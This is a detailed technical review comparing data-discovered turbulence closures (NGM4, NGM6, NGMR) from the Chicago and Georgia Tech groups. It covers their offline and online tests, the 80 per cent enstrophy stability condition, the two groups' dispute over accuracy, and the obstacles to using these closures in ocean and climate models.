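Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh tested NGM4 and NGM6 on the same four flows in which they had found them. They compared both with NGM2 and three eddy-viscosity closures: Smagorinsky, dynamic Smagorinsky and dynamic Leith. Testing a formula on the flows that produced it usually makes it look better than it is. That risk is smaller here because the Taylor series fixes every coefficient, so the four flows influenced only how many terms to keep. The researchers call NGM4 generalizable for the same reason.

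### Offline results

The table gives the offline results, with the figures for energy transfer averaged over the four flows.

| Closure | Correlation with the exact stress | Average energy transfer, as a share of the exact value | Backscatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smagorinsky, dynamic Smagorinsky, dynamic Leith | below 0.5 | too much damping | none |
| NGM2 | above 0.9 | 0 | none |
| NGM4 | about 0.99 | about 62% | yes |
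| NGM6 | about 0.99 | about 78% | yes |

(The stress correlations for NGM2 and the eddy-viscosity closures are general figures that the authors cite from earlier studies.)

The fourth-order term barely changes the stress pattern but improves the predicted energy transfer. NGM4 and NGM6 reproduced both the flow of energy to small scales and the backscatter.

The energy transfer predicted by the eddy-viscosity closures correlated negatively with the exact transfer. The authors interpreted this as a sign of excessive damping, but a correlation does not measure how strong the damping is. A negative correlation means that these closures tend to drain the most energy where the real flow drains less or sends energy back.

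The 62 per cent for NGM4 is a net figure, so the errors in the energy taken and returned can each be larger or smaller than the 38 per cent shortfall. Suppose the small eddies take 3 units of energy from the large ones and return 2, for a net transfer of 1. A closure that returned the right amount but took only 2.62 units would also score 62 per cent, although the amount it took would be only 13 per cent too low. The figure also varies between flows. Choi and colleagues at Georgia Tech obtained 46 to 82 per cent for NGM4 in nine data sets of their own.

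In the sine-wave example, NGM4 gave 24 per cent of the true energy transfer and NGM6 gave 50 per cent for the shortest wave the LES grid can represent. Both are almost exact for very long waves. If each kind of wave supplied half of the true transfer, NGM4 would give 62 per cent overall and NGM6 75 per cent, close to the measured values. Real turbulence also has eddies of every size in between, but most of the missing transfer probably comes from eddies near the grid scale.

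### Online results

The researchers then ran an LES with each closure. Every run with NGM2 became unstable, in all four flows and at every resolution. Runs with NGM4 and NGM6 stayed stable over long periods if the grid was fine enough. The group had already reported stable runs with higher-order terms in its March 2024 conference abstract, *Learning Stable and Generalizable Closed-form Equations for Geophysical Turbulence*. There it made the weaker claim that they performed "as well as or better than" traditional closures.

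NGM4 and NGM6 had their clearest advantage in the distribution of vorticity, whose tails contain the rare, very strong vortices. Both matched filtered DNS in the middle and the tails. The eddy-viscosity closures failed to reproduce the tails, especially in Cases 3 and 4, where the stirring force drives small eddies directly. Measuring the tails takes a long run, because on a grid with 512 points on a side, a one-in-a-million value appears only about once every four snapshots.

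These plots show vorticity divided by its standard deviation, so they compare only the shapes of the distributions. A closure that made every vortex half as strong would produce the same curve. Average enstrophy would reveal the difference, because it is half the square of that standard deviation when the average vorticity is zero. NGM4 and NGM6 also did better than the other closures on average enstrophy and average kinetic energy.

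They also gave better short-term forecasts of the vorticity. The researchers measured forecast time in eddy turnover times, 1/√⟨ω̄²⟩. This is roughly the time an eddy takes to turn, so fast and slow flows can be compared fairly.

The results for the spectra were less clear. At high wavenumbers, which correspond to the smallest resolved eddies, no closure reproduced the enstrophy clearly better than the rest. At low wavenumbers, the eddy-viscosity closures left the large eddies with too little enstrophy, which the researchers attribute to excessive damping. They found the same pattern in the energy spectra. NGM4's advantage was therefore in the large eddies and the rare strong vortices, although a closure acts most directly on the smallest resolved eddies.

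### The 80 per cent condition

An LES with NGM4 or NGM6 is stable only when its grid captures more than 80 per cent of the enstrophy in the DNS. The authors observed this limit in their simulations and did not derive it from the equations.

The researchers compare NGM4's enstrophy requirement with a rule of thumb for three-dimensional turbulence, which says that an LES should resolve at least 80 per cent of the kinetic energy. *Conditional diffusion denoising probabilistic model for super-resolution of atmospheric boundary layer* (2026) applies this rule to simulated wind near the ground. The two finest of its four grids resolved more than 80 per cent of the energy through most of the layer. Simulations on the coarser grids still ran, but their wind speeds near the ground were too low. Missing the energy threshold therefore makes a simulation less accurate, whereas an LES with NGM4 breaks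 down if it resolves too little enstrophy.

Enstrophy is also a much stricter measure, because small eddies hold so much of it. In a three-dimensional flow whose smallest eddies are 1,000 times smaller than its largest, Kolmogorov's theory makes the energy at wavenumber k proportional to k^(−5/3), so eddies down to about a tenth of the largest size hold 80 per cent of the energy. In a two-dimensional enstrophy cascade with the same range of sizes, energy is proportional to k⁻³ and enstrophy to 1/k, so each halving of the eddy size adds the same amount of enstrophy. To capture 80 per cent of the enstrophy, a grid has to resolve eddies 1,000^0.8, or about 250, times smaller than the largest, which makes it only about four times coarser than a grid that resolves everything. A steeper spectrum allows coarser grids, and Choi and colleagues found steeper spectra in two of their flows.

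The paper does not explain why enstrophy sets the limit, but viscosity is a likely reason. In a two-dimensional flow without walls, viscosity removes energy at a rate of exactly 2ν times the enstrophy. If the resolved eddies hold 80 per cent of the enstrophy, viscosity acting on them removes 80 per cent of the energy that it removes in the DNS. When the stirring force acts only on large eddies, the closure has to remove roughly the other 20 per cent. NGM4, with 62 per cent of the correct transfer, would remove about 12 of those 20, bringing the total to 92 per cent, while NGM2 would remove none. If the shortfall is modest, the small resolved eddies can make it up by growing slightly stronger, because viscosity then removes more energy from them. This estimate does not predict exactly when a simulation fails, and it suits Cases 3 and 4 less well because the force there also drives small eddies.

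The condition excludes any simulation that leaves most of the energy loss to the closure, which is how LES is normally used in three dimensions. In the three-dimensional example above, a grid that resolves 80 per cent of the energy captures less than 1 per cent of the viscous loss. Meeting the condition also takes more computation for flows with vigorous small eddies. In the main comparisons, Cases 3 and 4 used 16 times as many grid points as Cases 1 and 2. Because the limit is based on the enstrophy in the DNS, a modeller who cannot run a DNS has to estimate whether a grid meets it.

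### No online gain from the sixth-order term

NGM6 reproduced the energy transfer better than NGM4 offline, but online the two were about equally stable and accurate. This may be because NGM6 changes the total energy loss only slightly. According to the estimate based on viscosity, it would raise the loss from about 92 to about 96 per cent of the DNS value on a grid that captures 80 per cent of the enstrophy, and by less on a finer grid.

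The result matters in practice because high-order derivatives are hard to handle in a working model. NGM6 needs derivatives of the velocity up to fourth order, one order more than NGM4. On an ordinary grid, higher derivatives use values from cells further away, which is awkward near a coastline. Once duplicates that follow from incompressibility are removed, a two-dimensional solver has to compute 7 derivatives for the NGM4 stress and 12 for NGM6. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh suggest that NGM4 may be enough for uses such as ocean modelling.

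### "Strong cyclones"

In its announcement, the University of Chicago credited the model with "predicting extreme events like strong cyclones". The cyclones in these tests are values in one tail of the vorticity distribution. The flows are flat and have no clouds, heat or mountains, whereas real cyclones draw energy from temperature contrasts or condensing water vapour. The letter describes the tails more carefully, as representing "extreme weather" in a prototype of atmospheric circulation.

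The word "predicting" also needs qualifying. The test of extremes measured how often strong vortices occur over a long run, which is what a climate model needs to get right, but not whether an LES can forecast when and where a particular vortex will form. The short-term forecasts come closer to testing that, but the researchers used them to judge vorticity in general and did not score the extremes separately.

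### "Much less computational power"

According to the announcement, the model also used "much less computational power than a traditional computational model". Neither the announcement nor the main text of the letter includes figures to support this. The traditional model is presumably DNS, since the announcement describes a computer that has to work through every small interaction.

A grid 8 times coarser than the DNS grid in each direction has 64 times fewer points. It also needs about 8 times fewer time steps, because each step usually has to be short enough that the fluid crosses no more than about one cell. Together these reduce the computation by a factor of about 512, not counting what the closure adds. The factor is about 64 for a grid 4 times coarser and about 4,096 for one 16 times coarser.

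The closure takes too little computing time to change this much. In *Physics-informed data-driven inference of an interpretable equivariant LES model*, Ugliotti, Choi and colleagues (2026) timed several closures using the same numerical method and hardware, on grids with 128 to 1,024 points on a side. NGMR, their extension of NGM4, ran about twice as fast as dynamic Smagorinsky. Their ratios imply that an LES with NGM4 took between a quarter and a third as long as one with dynamic Smagorinsky on the same grid. They call their implementations naive, so the ratios are rough, and they did not report how the running times compare with that of a DNS. Anyone could make that comparison with envfluids' Py2D, which runs both DNS and LES with all the closures in the Chicago tests.

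Nearly all of the saving over DNS comes from the coarser grid, so any closure run on that grid provides it. NGM4 would save more computing power if it could match the accuracy of an eddy-viscosity closure while running on a coarser grid than that closure. The main comparisons do not test this, because every closure in a given flow runs on the same grid. The 80 per cent condition could also put NGM4 at a disadvantage, since eddy-viscosity closures can run on grids that are too coarse for NGM4.

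### The closures it was compared with

The main online tests compare NGM4 with eddy-viscosity closures that cannot produce backscatter. Stronger closures already existed, some from the same group. Guan and colleagues (2026) tuned three closures until simulations using them matched the DNS energy spectrum. These were the Smagorinsky closure, the Leith closure, and one by Malte Jansen and Isaac Held that returns energy to the large eddies. Comparing NGM4 directly with these tuned versions, and with those that use Guan and Hassanzadeh's theoretical constants, would show how much of its advantage in the extremes remains.

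The Chicago scientists also call NGM4 the first closure to excel in both offline and online tests. Their introduction contradicts this unless they mean only closures written as formulas, because they accept there that some neural networks meet all three of their requirements. Their main comparisons include no neural networks, scale-similarity models or mixed models. Ugliotti and colleagues included a scale-similarity model and a dynamic mixed model when they tested NGM4 at higher Reynolds numbers.

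## An independent discovery and a dispute over accuracy, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, two months after the Chicago preprint appeared, Roman Grigoriev's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) posted a paper that reaches the same two-term closure by a different method. The group revised the paper in April 2026 and published it in *Physical Review E* that year. Ugliotti and colleagues in the group posted a second paper on 18 February 2026 and revised it in October. They ran simulations with the closure and found it much less accurate than the Chicago scientists had. They proposed their own closure, NGMR, which adds a separate evolving field for the smallest eddies.

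Chicago's March 2024 abstract, *Learning Stable and Generalizable Closed-form Equations for Geophysical Turbulence*, shows that the group found the closure first. Georgia Tech's first paper cites Chicago's earlier rediscovery of NGM2 but presents the two-term closure as having no counterpart in the literature. This overlooks the series expansions of the 1980s and 1990s. Georgia Tech's second paper adopts the name NGM4 and credits Chicago with it.

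### Candidates built from symmetry

The Georgia Tech group used SPIDER (sparse physics-informed discovery of empirical relations), a method that Grigoriev and his co-workers had developed for finding equations in data. SPIDER and the relevance vector machine both compute a list of candidate terms and search for a short combination that fits, and they differ mainly in their lists of candidate terms.

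The Chicago library had separate entries, such as (∂ū/∂x)², for each stress component, so it allowed formulas that no fluid could obey. For example, if τ₁₁ depended on (∂ū/∂x)² alone, the same flow would have a different stress if the x and y axes were rotated. The Chicago search avoided these formulas only because the data did not support them.

From the start, SPIDER uses only candidates that change in the same way as the stress when the axes turn. Each candidate is a complete set of components, such as (∂ūᵢ/∂xₖ)(∂ūⱼ/∂xₖ), with one coefficient for the whole set. The Chicago search had to find 15 coefficients to arrive at NGM4, whereas SPIDER had to find two.

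The symmetry also provides a check. In a flat flow the stress has a pressure-like part, which stays the same when the axes turn, and a remainder with two independent components, which mix only with each other. SPIDER builds a list for each part and fits the two parts separately. If both fits give the same equation with the same coefficients, that equation is less likely to be an accident of the data.

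For evolution equations, the group used a homogeneous regression. An ordinary regression needs the user to put one quantity on the left-hand side and explain it with the others. A homogeneous one treats all the terms alike and looks for weights that make their sum as close to zero as possible:

c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + c₃F₃ + … ≈ 0

Here each F is a candidate term and each c is its weight. The weights cannot all be zero.

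The training data came from nine DNS runs of three flows, each at viscosities of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. In flow F1, a steady force drives small eddies, and energy moves to larger ones. Flow F2 starts from F1 with the force switched off, so its vortices merge until only a few large ones remain. In flow F3, the force drives large eddies, and enstrophy moves to smaller ones. None of the simulations includes drag. Viscosity identifies these flows more reliably than the Reynolds number, because the two Georgia Tech papers calculate Reynolds numbers differently. The first gives a Reynolds number of 1 million for flows with a viscosity of 10⁻⁶, while the second gives 2 million for one flow with that viscosity and 500,000 for another.

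### NGM4 from what NGM2 leaves over

SPIDER's first fit to the subgrid stress returned NGM2, the same model the Chicago search had found in 2023. The Georgia Tech group then subtracted NGM2 from the exact stress and fitted what was left. This second fit returned the fourth-order term, and the two results together make NGM4.

Subtracting NGM2 from the stress makes the fourth-order term much easier to find. For the sine wave 2.6 filter widths long, this term supplies only 19 per cent of the mean stress but 84 per cent of the part that NGM2 leaves out, so it is the largest term in a fit to that remainder. In a fit to the whole stress it is much smaller than another term, and a researcher who stops at the elbow of an L-curve will probably discard it.

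The Chicago scientists wrote in their abstract that the additional terms emerge only when the search considers energy transfer as well as the usual fit to the stress. This holds for a search that fits everything at once and stops at the elbow, but the Georgia Tech result shows that fitting the stress in stages finds the same term without any information about energy. Fitting in stages still requires a decision to examine a remainder that may be only a few per cent of the stress, and the energy transfer gives a physical reason to do so.

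### Why the series stopped at fourth order

A third round, applied to what NGM4 does not capture, produced no reliable formula on a coarse grid. It did not find the next term of the Taylor series, which the Chicago search had found as part of NGM6.

The missing part contains the Reynolds stress R, which comes from unresolved eddies interacting among themselves. A sine wave shows why R is hard to express through the resolved flow. If the filter multiplies the wave's amplitude by a factor g, the Reynolds stress makes up a share (1 − g)² of the mean stress:

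| Length of the wave | g | Share of the mean stress from R |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 filter widths | 0.78 | 5% |
| 1 filter width | 0.19 | 65% |
| ½ filter width | 0.001 | more than 99% |

The Georgia Tech filter is three grid spacings wide, and the solver discards the shortest third of the waves to avoid numerical errors. The shortest remaining wave is therefore one filter width long, the same as in the Chicago work. Waves half that length, which the LES does not represent, produce a stress that is almost entirely R.

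Ugliotti and colleagues therefore describe the series for R as a good approximation in the continuum limit, where the grid is fine enough to represent all the waves. They also found that high-order derivatives were noisy and made simulations unstable. The Chicago group's arbitrary-precision arithmetic removes rounding errors but cannot restore waves that the grid is too coarse to represent.

### An equation for the smallest eddies

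Instead of a formula for R, the group looked for an equation for how R changes. In the resulting closure, NGMR, the stress is NGM4 plus R, and the LES carries R forward in time together with the velocity. SPIDER found the following equation from both the pressure-like part and the remainder, in all nine data sets:

∂Rᵢⱼ/∂t + ūₖ ∂Rᵢⱼ/∂xₖ = Rᵢₖ ∂ūⱼ/∂xₖ + Rⱼₖ ∂ūᵢ/∂xₖ + ν∇²Rᵢⱼ − αI Rᵢⱼ

I = √(|S|² + ω̄²)

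The left side of the equation is the rate of change of R for an observer drifting with the resolved flow. The fit gave the drift term, ūₖ ∂Rᵢⱼ/∂xₖ, a coefficient close to 1. It must be exactly 1 for the equation to hold for every observer moving past the flow at a steady speed.

The first two terms on the right describe how the large eddies stretch and turn the small ones. Older Reynolds-averaged models, which compute only the mean flow and represent all the eddies by a formula, contain similar terms with the opposite sign. Ugliotti and colleagues attribute the change of sign to the flow being two-dimensional. It can arise, for example, when the large flow stretches a ripple a few filter widths long. The ripple gains energy, but it also gets longer, so the filter removes less of it and R shrinks. For a ripple much shorter than the filter width, nearly all the energy is unresolved, so stretching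 increases R, as in the older models.

The term ν∇²Rᵢⱼ is ordinary viscosity, which smooths R out.

The last term makes R decay. In the data, the decay rate was comparable to the typical vorticity, so it was set by the large eddies. Dimensional analysis had suggested a rate proportional to ν/Δ², the rate at which viscosity erases structures of size Δ. The group tried several combinations of strain and vorticity, and the best fit came from I, with a constant α between 0.1 and 0.25 depending on the training set. For the simulations they set α to 1/4. At the centre of a vortex that turns like a solid body, R then falls by a factor of about 2.7 in a third of a turn. The first paper had used half the strain rate as the decay rate, which would leave R almost undamped in such a vortex, because the strain there is close to zero.

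Much of the equation can also be derived by hand. Differentiating the leading term of the series for R with respect to time gives the drift term, the stretching terms and the viscous term with the same coefficients. It also gives terms that cannot be written using R and the resolved flow without higher derivatives. The decay term, −αI R, replaces these terms and depends on data more than any other part of the equation. Ugliotti and colleagues identify it as the main limit on the accuracy of NGMR at high Reynolds numbers.

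### Setting the size of R, and added damping

Every term in the equation is proportional to R, so if R is a solution, 2R is too, and if R starts at zero it stays there. The equation therefore doesn't determine how strong the unresolved eddies should be, and R can vanish or grow without limit.

To fix this, the group separated R into its pressure-like part, whose size is k, and a remainder, ℛ. The equation for ℛ contains the term kSᵢⱼ, which acts as a source. The group then replaced the evolution equation for k with the first term of its Taylor series:

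k = (Δ⁶/6,912)(∂∇²ūᵢ/∂xₘ)(∂∇²ūᵢ/∂xₘ)

The resolved flow now sets the size of k, and k sets the size of ℛ. Errors in k matter less than errors in ℛ because the pressure-like part of the stress does not change the energy transfer. The group tested the model on a forced flow, starting ℛ from its exact value, its Taylor series and zero. The long-run statistics were indistinguishable, so a user does not need DNS to start the model. The test does not cover short forecasts, where the starting value could matter more.

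With this change the simulations were stable, but energy built up slightly in the smallest resolved eddies. The group therefore added a damping term to the equation for the velocity and another to the equation for ℛ:

(Δ⁵/20,736)(ℛₖₗℛₖₗ)^(1/4) ∇⁶ūᵢ

(Δ⁶/1,728) I ∇⁶ℛᵢⱼ

The operator ∇⁶ takes six derivatives, so a wave four times longer than another decays 4,096 times more slowly. The damping removes the smallest resolved ripples quickly and hardly affects the large eddies.

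SPIDER did not find these terms. Ugliotti and colleagues say the terms can take any form that has the right units and symmetries, leaves the large eddies alone and stops the build-up. They chose α = 1/4, the top of the fitted range, because it gave the most accurate simulations. Their conclusion that NGMR "requires no adjustable parameters" is therefore true only if the user accepts these choices. They used the same values for all their flows, but they chose α partly based on the tests they then used to compare NGMR with other closures.

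### Accuracy offline

The table gives offline results from the first paper for flow F1 at a viscosity of 10⁻⁶, the hardest case for NGM4. The filter width is 1/64 of the domain width, close to the size of the eddies.

| Closure | Correlation with the exact stress | Correlation with the exact energy transfer at each point | Net energy transfer, as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Smagorinsky | 0.3% | 22% | 129% |
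| Dynamic mixed model | 71% | 27% | 131% |
| NGM2 | 88.4% | 0 | 0 |
| NGM4 | 95.4% | 72% | 46% |
| NGMR | 99.3% | 97% | 103% |

The comparison favours NGMR because the group took R from the DNS instead of computing it from the evolution equation. This R is part of the exact answer, and an LES would not have it. The last row therefore shows what NGMR could achieve if its equation for R were perfect.

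Even so, the results for NGM4 show that a model can match the stress closely and still get the energy transfer wrong. In flow F3 at the same viscosity, NGM4 had a correlation of 99.99 per cent with the exact stress but supplied only 56 per cent of the net transfer. It also did worse as the viscosity fell, supplying 59 per cent of the net transfer in flow F1 at a viscosity of 10⁻⁴ but 46 per cent at 10⁻⁶.

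NGMR overestimated the net transfer by 3 to 5 per cent in all nine data sets. One likely reason is that it includes all of R but cuts off the Leonard and cross stresses after the fourth order. The sixth-order parts of those stresses partly cancel the sixth-order part of R, so leaving them out makes the total too large. For the stretched sine wave 2.6 filter widths long, adding the exact R to NGM4 gives 105 per cent of the true energy transfer.

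The second paper traces the errors to the three parts of the stress in flow F1. The Leonard stress contributes almost nothing to the net energy transfer, and the cross stress contributes most of it when the filter is narrow. At individual points, all three parts contribute about equally. NGM4 includes the leading part of the cross stress, so it gets much of the net transfer right with a narrow filter but loses accuracy as R grows. On maps of flow F1, NGM4 nearly matched the DNS inside vortices but got the width of the thin filaments between them wrong.

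Ugliotti and colleagues used a stricter score than the ordinary correlation for these later tests. It divides the average product of the predicted and exact values by the larger of their two mean squares. A closure that gave half the true stress everywhere would score 0.5, compared with 1 under the ordinary correlation. NGM4 still outperformed the similarity, dynamic mixed and dynamic Smagorinsky closures at predicting both the stress and the energy transfer at each point.

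The group tested the evolution equation separately by calculating how fast R changed in the DNS and comparing this with the equation's right-hand side. The agreement was very close when the filter was narrow compared with the main vortices, and it declined as the filter width approached their size.

### Online tests on decaying flows

In the online tests, the LES computed R itself. The group first simulated decaying turbulence from 12 starting flows, at viscosities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. The LES grids had 128 and 256 points on a side, 16 and 32 times coarser than the DNS grids.

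Dynamic Smagorinsky and the dynamic mixed model removed far too much energy, partly because the group clipped their backscatter to keep them stable. NGM4 and the similarity model did better, and NGMR came closest to the filtered DNS. It followed the total enstrophy through the sudden dips when two vortices merge, and it was the only closure to match the energy transfer and backscatter throughout. Late in the lower-viscosity runs, a single pair of vortices remains and backscatter almost disappears. NGMR reproduced this decline, while backscatter in the other closures that allow it leveled off above zero.

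The closures differed most in their forecasts. At a viscosity of 10⁻⁵, NGMR's vorticity stayed almost perfectly correlated with the DNS for about 180 eddy turnover times, while the other closures began to drift immediately. At 10⁻⁷, NGMR remained strongly correlated for about 250 turnover times, while the others lost all correlation after about 80. These times are long because a decaying flow soon consists of a few large vortices, which are easier to follow than the eddies in a continually stirred flow. They therefore do not indicate how far ahead NGMR could forecast weather.

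### Online tests on forced flows

The group also simulated two flows with drag and the same form of forcing as in the Chicago study, both at a viscosity of 10⁻⁶. The training data did not include drag, so these flows test whether the equation for R applies more widely.

Flow F5, the harder of the two, contains many small vortices. Energy moves to large scales and enstrophy to small ones. The LES grid had 512 points on a side, compared with 8,192 for the DNS. NGM4 reproduced the energy spectrum well for eddies larger than the forcing scale, but for smaller eddies, it and the similarity model were the least accurate of the five closures. NGM4 gave a fairly accurate distribution of backscatter but strongly underestimated the transfer to small scales. NGMR reproduced both parts of the spectrum and both directions of transfer.

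The vorticity results partly support the Chicago findings. NGM4 captured the tails of the distribution better than the dynamic Smagorinsky and dynamic mixed closures did, but it was wrong in the middle, where those closures were reasonably accurate. NGMR matched the whole curve. The two groups therefore agree that NGM4 represents extremes better than a clipped eddy viscosity, but they disagree about the rest of the distribution and about the spectrum.

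In flow F4 the force drives large eddies, so the group could test NGMR with much wider filters. NGMR's energy spectrum stayed accurate with filters up to about a third as wide as the main vortices, and its vorticity distribution with filters up to about two thirds as wide. The group did not report the other closures for this flow, so the results do not show how much sooner NGM4 would have failed.

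NGMR takes longer to run than NGM4 because it has to track an extra field. Ugliotti and colleagues describe it as about "0.5 times slower" on the same grid, which could mean that a run takes one and a half times as long or twice as long. Either way, the increase is small compared with the roughly eightfold increase from halving the grid spacing.

### The Reynolds number at the filter scale

Ugliotti and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the Chicago group's choice of lower Reynolds numbers and filters that are narrower relative to the eddies.

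The argument depends on where the resolved flow loses its energy. Some of it goes directly to viscosity, at a rate 2νSᵢⱼSᵢⱼ, and some passes to the unresolved eddies through the subgrid stress, at the rate P. The ratio of the two is the Reynolds number at the filter scale:

Re_Δ = P / (2νSᵢⱼSᵢⱼ)

When Re_Δ is far below 1, viscosity removes nearly all the energy and the closure has little effect. A simulation can then be accurate even if its closure is not, and viscosity can hide an instability. When Re_Δ is far above 1, the closure controls the energy budget. A wider filter or a lower viscosity raises Re_Δ. Ugliotti and colleagues argue that researchers should test closures with Re_Δ above 1, and preferably far above it, because those are the conditions in which modellers need closures. In flow F5, the filter was about nine times wider than the length at which Re_Δ equals 1.

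The group found that NGM4 became unstable in this range unless they added damping. The same happened to a neural-network closure that Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues published in 2021, which had also been stable in its original tests at lower Reynolds numbers.

The two groups' results on stability can be reconciled. In the Chicago tests, NGM4 was stable only when the grid captured more than 80 per cent of the enstrophy. If forcing and drag act mainly on the resolved eddies, the subgrid stress then accounts for at most about 20 per cent of the viscous energy loss, so Re_Δ is no more than about 20/80, or 0.25. For Re_Δ to exceed 1, the grid would have to capture less than half the enstrophy. The Georgia Tech tests therefore lie outside the range in which Chicago found NGM4 stable, and both groups found that it fails there on its own.

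Other researchers also treat added damping as normal. *A Symplectic Theory of Turbulence Closure* (2026) states that gradient models in general can inject spurious energy and make simulations blow up, because nothing in them strictly limits the energy. Suresh Babu, Sadam and Lermusiaux (2026) write in a summary of their manuscript, *Modified Dynamic Mixed Subgrid-scale Models for Geophysical Flows*, that closures for geophysical flows typically need to balance damping with backscatter. NGMR also needs damping, so that need alone does not favour NGMR over NGM4.

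### How the comparison stabilised NGM4

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than that on stability because the Georgia Tech comparison does not fully document its NGM4 runs. Ugliotti and colleagues report that NGM4 without damping became unstable at high Reynolds numbers, yet their online results include NGM4 at a viscosity as low as 10⁻⁷. They presumably stabilised those runs but do not explain how, although they do specify the clipping for the dynamic Smagorinsky and dynamic mixed closures and the damping for NGMR.

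The damping for NGMR would not work for NGM4 without changes, because its strength in the velocity equation depends on ℛ, a field that NGM4 does not have. The group could have estimated ℛ from the Taylor series or used a different kind of damping, and each choice could change the results. Damping acts mainly on the smallest resolved eddies, where NGM4 performed worst, so some of the error may come from the damping rather than the formula.

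The offline tests avoid this problem because they involve no running simulation and the group applied no stabilisation. In these tests, NGM4 supplied only about half of the net transfer in several flows. It would therefore probably lose accuracy online at high Re_Δ whatever damping it received, though perhaps by less than the comparison suggests.

Jakhar posted the latest version of the Chicago preprint on 1 January 2026, seven weeks before the challenge, so it does not answer the criticism. Searches found no later reply from the Chicago group. Both groups have published their code, so other researchers could check Georgia Tech's explanation by running NGM4 on the Chicago flows and lowering the viscosity in steps, with the same damping for NGM4 and NGMR.

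## From test flows to ocean and atmosphere models

Both groups tested NGM4 in flat, idealised flows without coastlines. In February 2026 the University of Chicago said the scientists were working with other teams to test the equation on ocean currents and other real-world flows. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published test of NGM4 in an ocean model or in three dimensions. The available evidence comes from NGM2 and similar closures, which modellers have used in ocean and weather models with extra smoothing or damping.

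### Heat and the third dimension

On paper, the series extends easily to other quantities. For a Gaussian filter, its derivation compares filtering two waves before and after multiplying them, and the result does not depend on what the waves represent. Replacing one velocity with the temperature T gives the heat that unresolved eddies carry:

filtered(uᵢT) − ūᵢT̄ = (Δ²/12)(∂ūᵢ/∂xₖ)(∂T̄/∂xₖ) + (Δ⁴/288)(∂²ūᵢ/∂xₖ∂xₗ)(∂²T̄/∂xₖ∂xₗ) + …

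Salt and water vapour have the same expansion. Jakhar and colleagues expect similar closures in any system whose equations contain a quadratic term, meaning a product of two variables.

The fourth-order term may matter less for heat than for momentum. If J is the heat flux above, the resolved flow loses temperature variations to small scales at a rate of −Jᵢ∂T̄/∂xᵢ. With only the second-order term, this is

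−(Δ²/12) Sᵢₖ (∂T̄/∂xᵢ)(∂T̄/∂xₖ)

The rate is positive where the flow squeezes the fluid along the temperature gradient and negative where the flow stretches the fluid along that gradient. Unlike NGM2's kinetic energy transfer, it does not cancel in two dimensions. Vorticity in a two-dimensional flow obeys the same kind of equation as temperature, so NGM2 can capture the transfer of enstrophy even though it misses that of kinetic energy. However, NGM2 reproduced the backscatter of potential energy poorly in the group's convection tests.

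In three dimensions the formulas keep their form, with sums over three directions, but NGM2 no longer has zero energy transfer. Suppose the flow stretches or squeezes the fluid at rates a, b and c along three perpendicular axes. The rates add up to zero because the fluid does not compress, and the transfer is

P = −(Δ²/12)(a³ + b³ + c³) = −(Δ²/4)abc

In three dimensions, energy moves to small scales where the flow stretches the fluid along two axes and squeezes it along the third, and backscatter occurs where the flow stretches it along one axis and squeezes it along two. NGM2 therefore transfers energy both ways in three dimensions, yet simulations with it still became unstable, as they did in two. The fourth-order term supplies what NGM2 lacks in two dimensions, but NGM2 may lack something else in three.

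Recent three-dimensional studies still use the second-order model. *Developing Machine Learning Models of Subgrid Turbulent Transport* (2026) uses it as a baseline for neural networks in simulations of the sun. *A posteriori study of Thermal-Large Eddy Simulation in solar receiver operating conditions* (2026) includes it among the closures for a heated flow, along with a warning that closures of this type are prone to numerical instability.

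### Grids, coasts and clouds

The grid cells of a working model are rarely square. On a grid of latitude and longitude, a cell at 60° north is half as wide from east to west as from north to south. If the filter follows the grid, each direction has its own width, Δₓ or Δ_y, and its own coefficient in the series. For a resolved flow with velocity gradients A = [[a, b], [c, −a]], the energy transfer of NGM2 is then

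P = −[(Δₓ² − Δ_y²)/12](a² + bc)a

which is zero for every flow only if the two widths are equal. The contrast is greater in the vertical, where cells are much thinner. Khani and Waite, in *An Anisotropic Subgrid-Scale Parameterization for Large-Eddy Simulations of Stratified Turbulence*, note that atmosphere and ocean modellers often define horizontal and vertical closures separately for this reason.

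The derivatives are also harder to calculate. The Chicago solver uses spectral methods, which differentiate every wave on the grid exactly. Many ocean models instead take differences between neighbouring cells. For a wave four cells long, the simplest centred difference gives only 64 per cent of the true gradient, so a product of two such gradients is 41 per cent of its correct size. For a wave two cells long, the calculated gradient is zero. Offsetting the velocity points by half a cell, as many models do, raises the 64 per cent figure to 90 per cent. These errors are largest near the grid scale, where the series already loses accuracy.

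Coastlines raise a different problem, because a filter near the shore averages over both water and land. Suresh Babu, Sadam and Lermusiaux (2025), in *Evaluation of Analytical Turbulence Closures for Quasi-Geostrophic Ocean Flows with Coastal Boundaries*, simulated single-layer flows past round islands and capes. They treated land as a nearly impermeable porous material that exerts a strong drag on the water. Near the shore, filtering this drag creates additional subgrid terms that a Taylor series for the product of two velocities does not include. They tested only the Smagorinsky and Leith closures and their dynamic versions, and concluded that coastal flows need new closures. They also cite global ocean simulations in which neural-network closures produced unphysical patterns near coasts.

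Resolution may be the largest obstacle. NGM4 was stable in the Chicago tests only on grids that captured over 80 per cent of the DNS enstrophy, and nobody can run a DNS of an ocean, where motions range from thousands of kilometres down to millimetres. Guan and Hassanzadeh write that the approach "requires high LES resolution" and that eddy-viscosity and backscatter closures can work on coarser grids.

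Climate models also need formulas for processes that are not eddies, including some in ice, soil and living things. A gradient series cannot supply all of these formulas. Condensation in clouds, for example, starts at a threshold, so it does not have the form of a product of two smooth fields. If half of a grid cell has a relative humidity of 80 per cent and the other half is saturated, the average is 90 per cent. A model that uses only the average predicts no cloud, although half the cell is cloudy.

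### Zanna and Bolton's formula in an ocean model

The most detailed evidence on a gradient closure in a working ocean model comes from *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (Perezhogin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024). The researchers put Zanna and Bolton's formula into MOM6, an ocean model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory that is also used as the ocean component of climate models. The full gradient model has extra terms for the convergence and spreading of horizontal flow in a layered ocean. Zanna and Bolton's formula lacks these terms, and the researchers did not add them because they made simulations less stable in a few trials.

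Their first test was a wind-driven basin with two layers of water. They simulated 20 years on a 1/4° grid, with cells about 25 km wide, and compared the results with a 1/64° simulation. Every run also included biharmonic Smagorinsky friction. This uses four derivatives instead of two, so for a given viscosity it damps a wave 16 times as fast as one twice as long.

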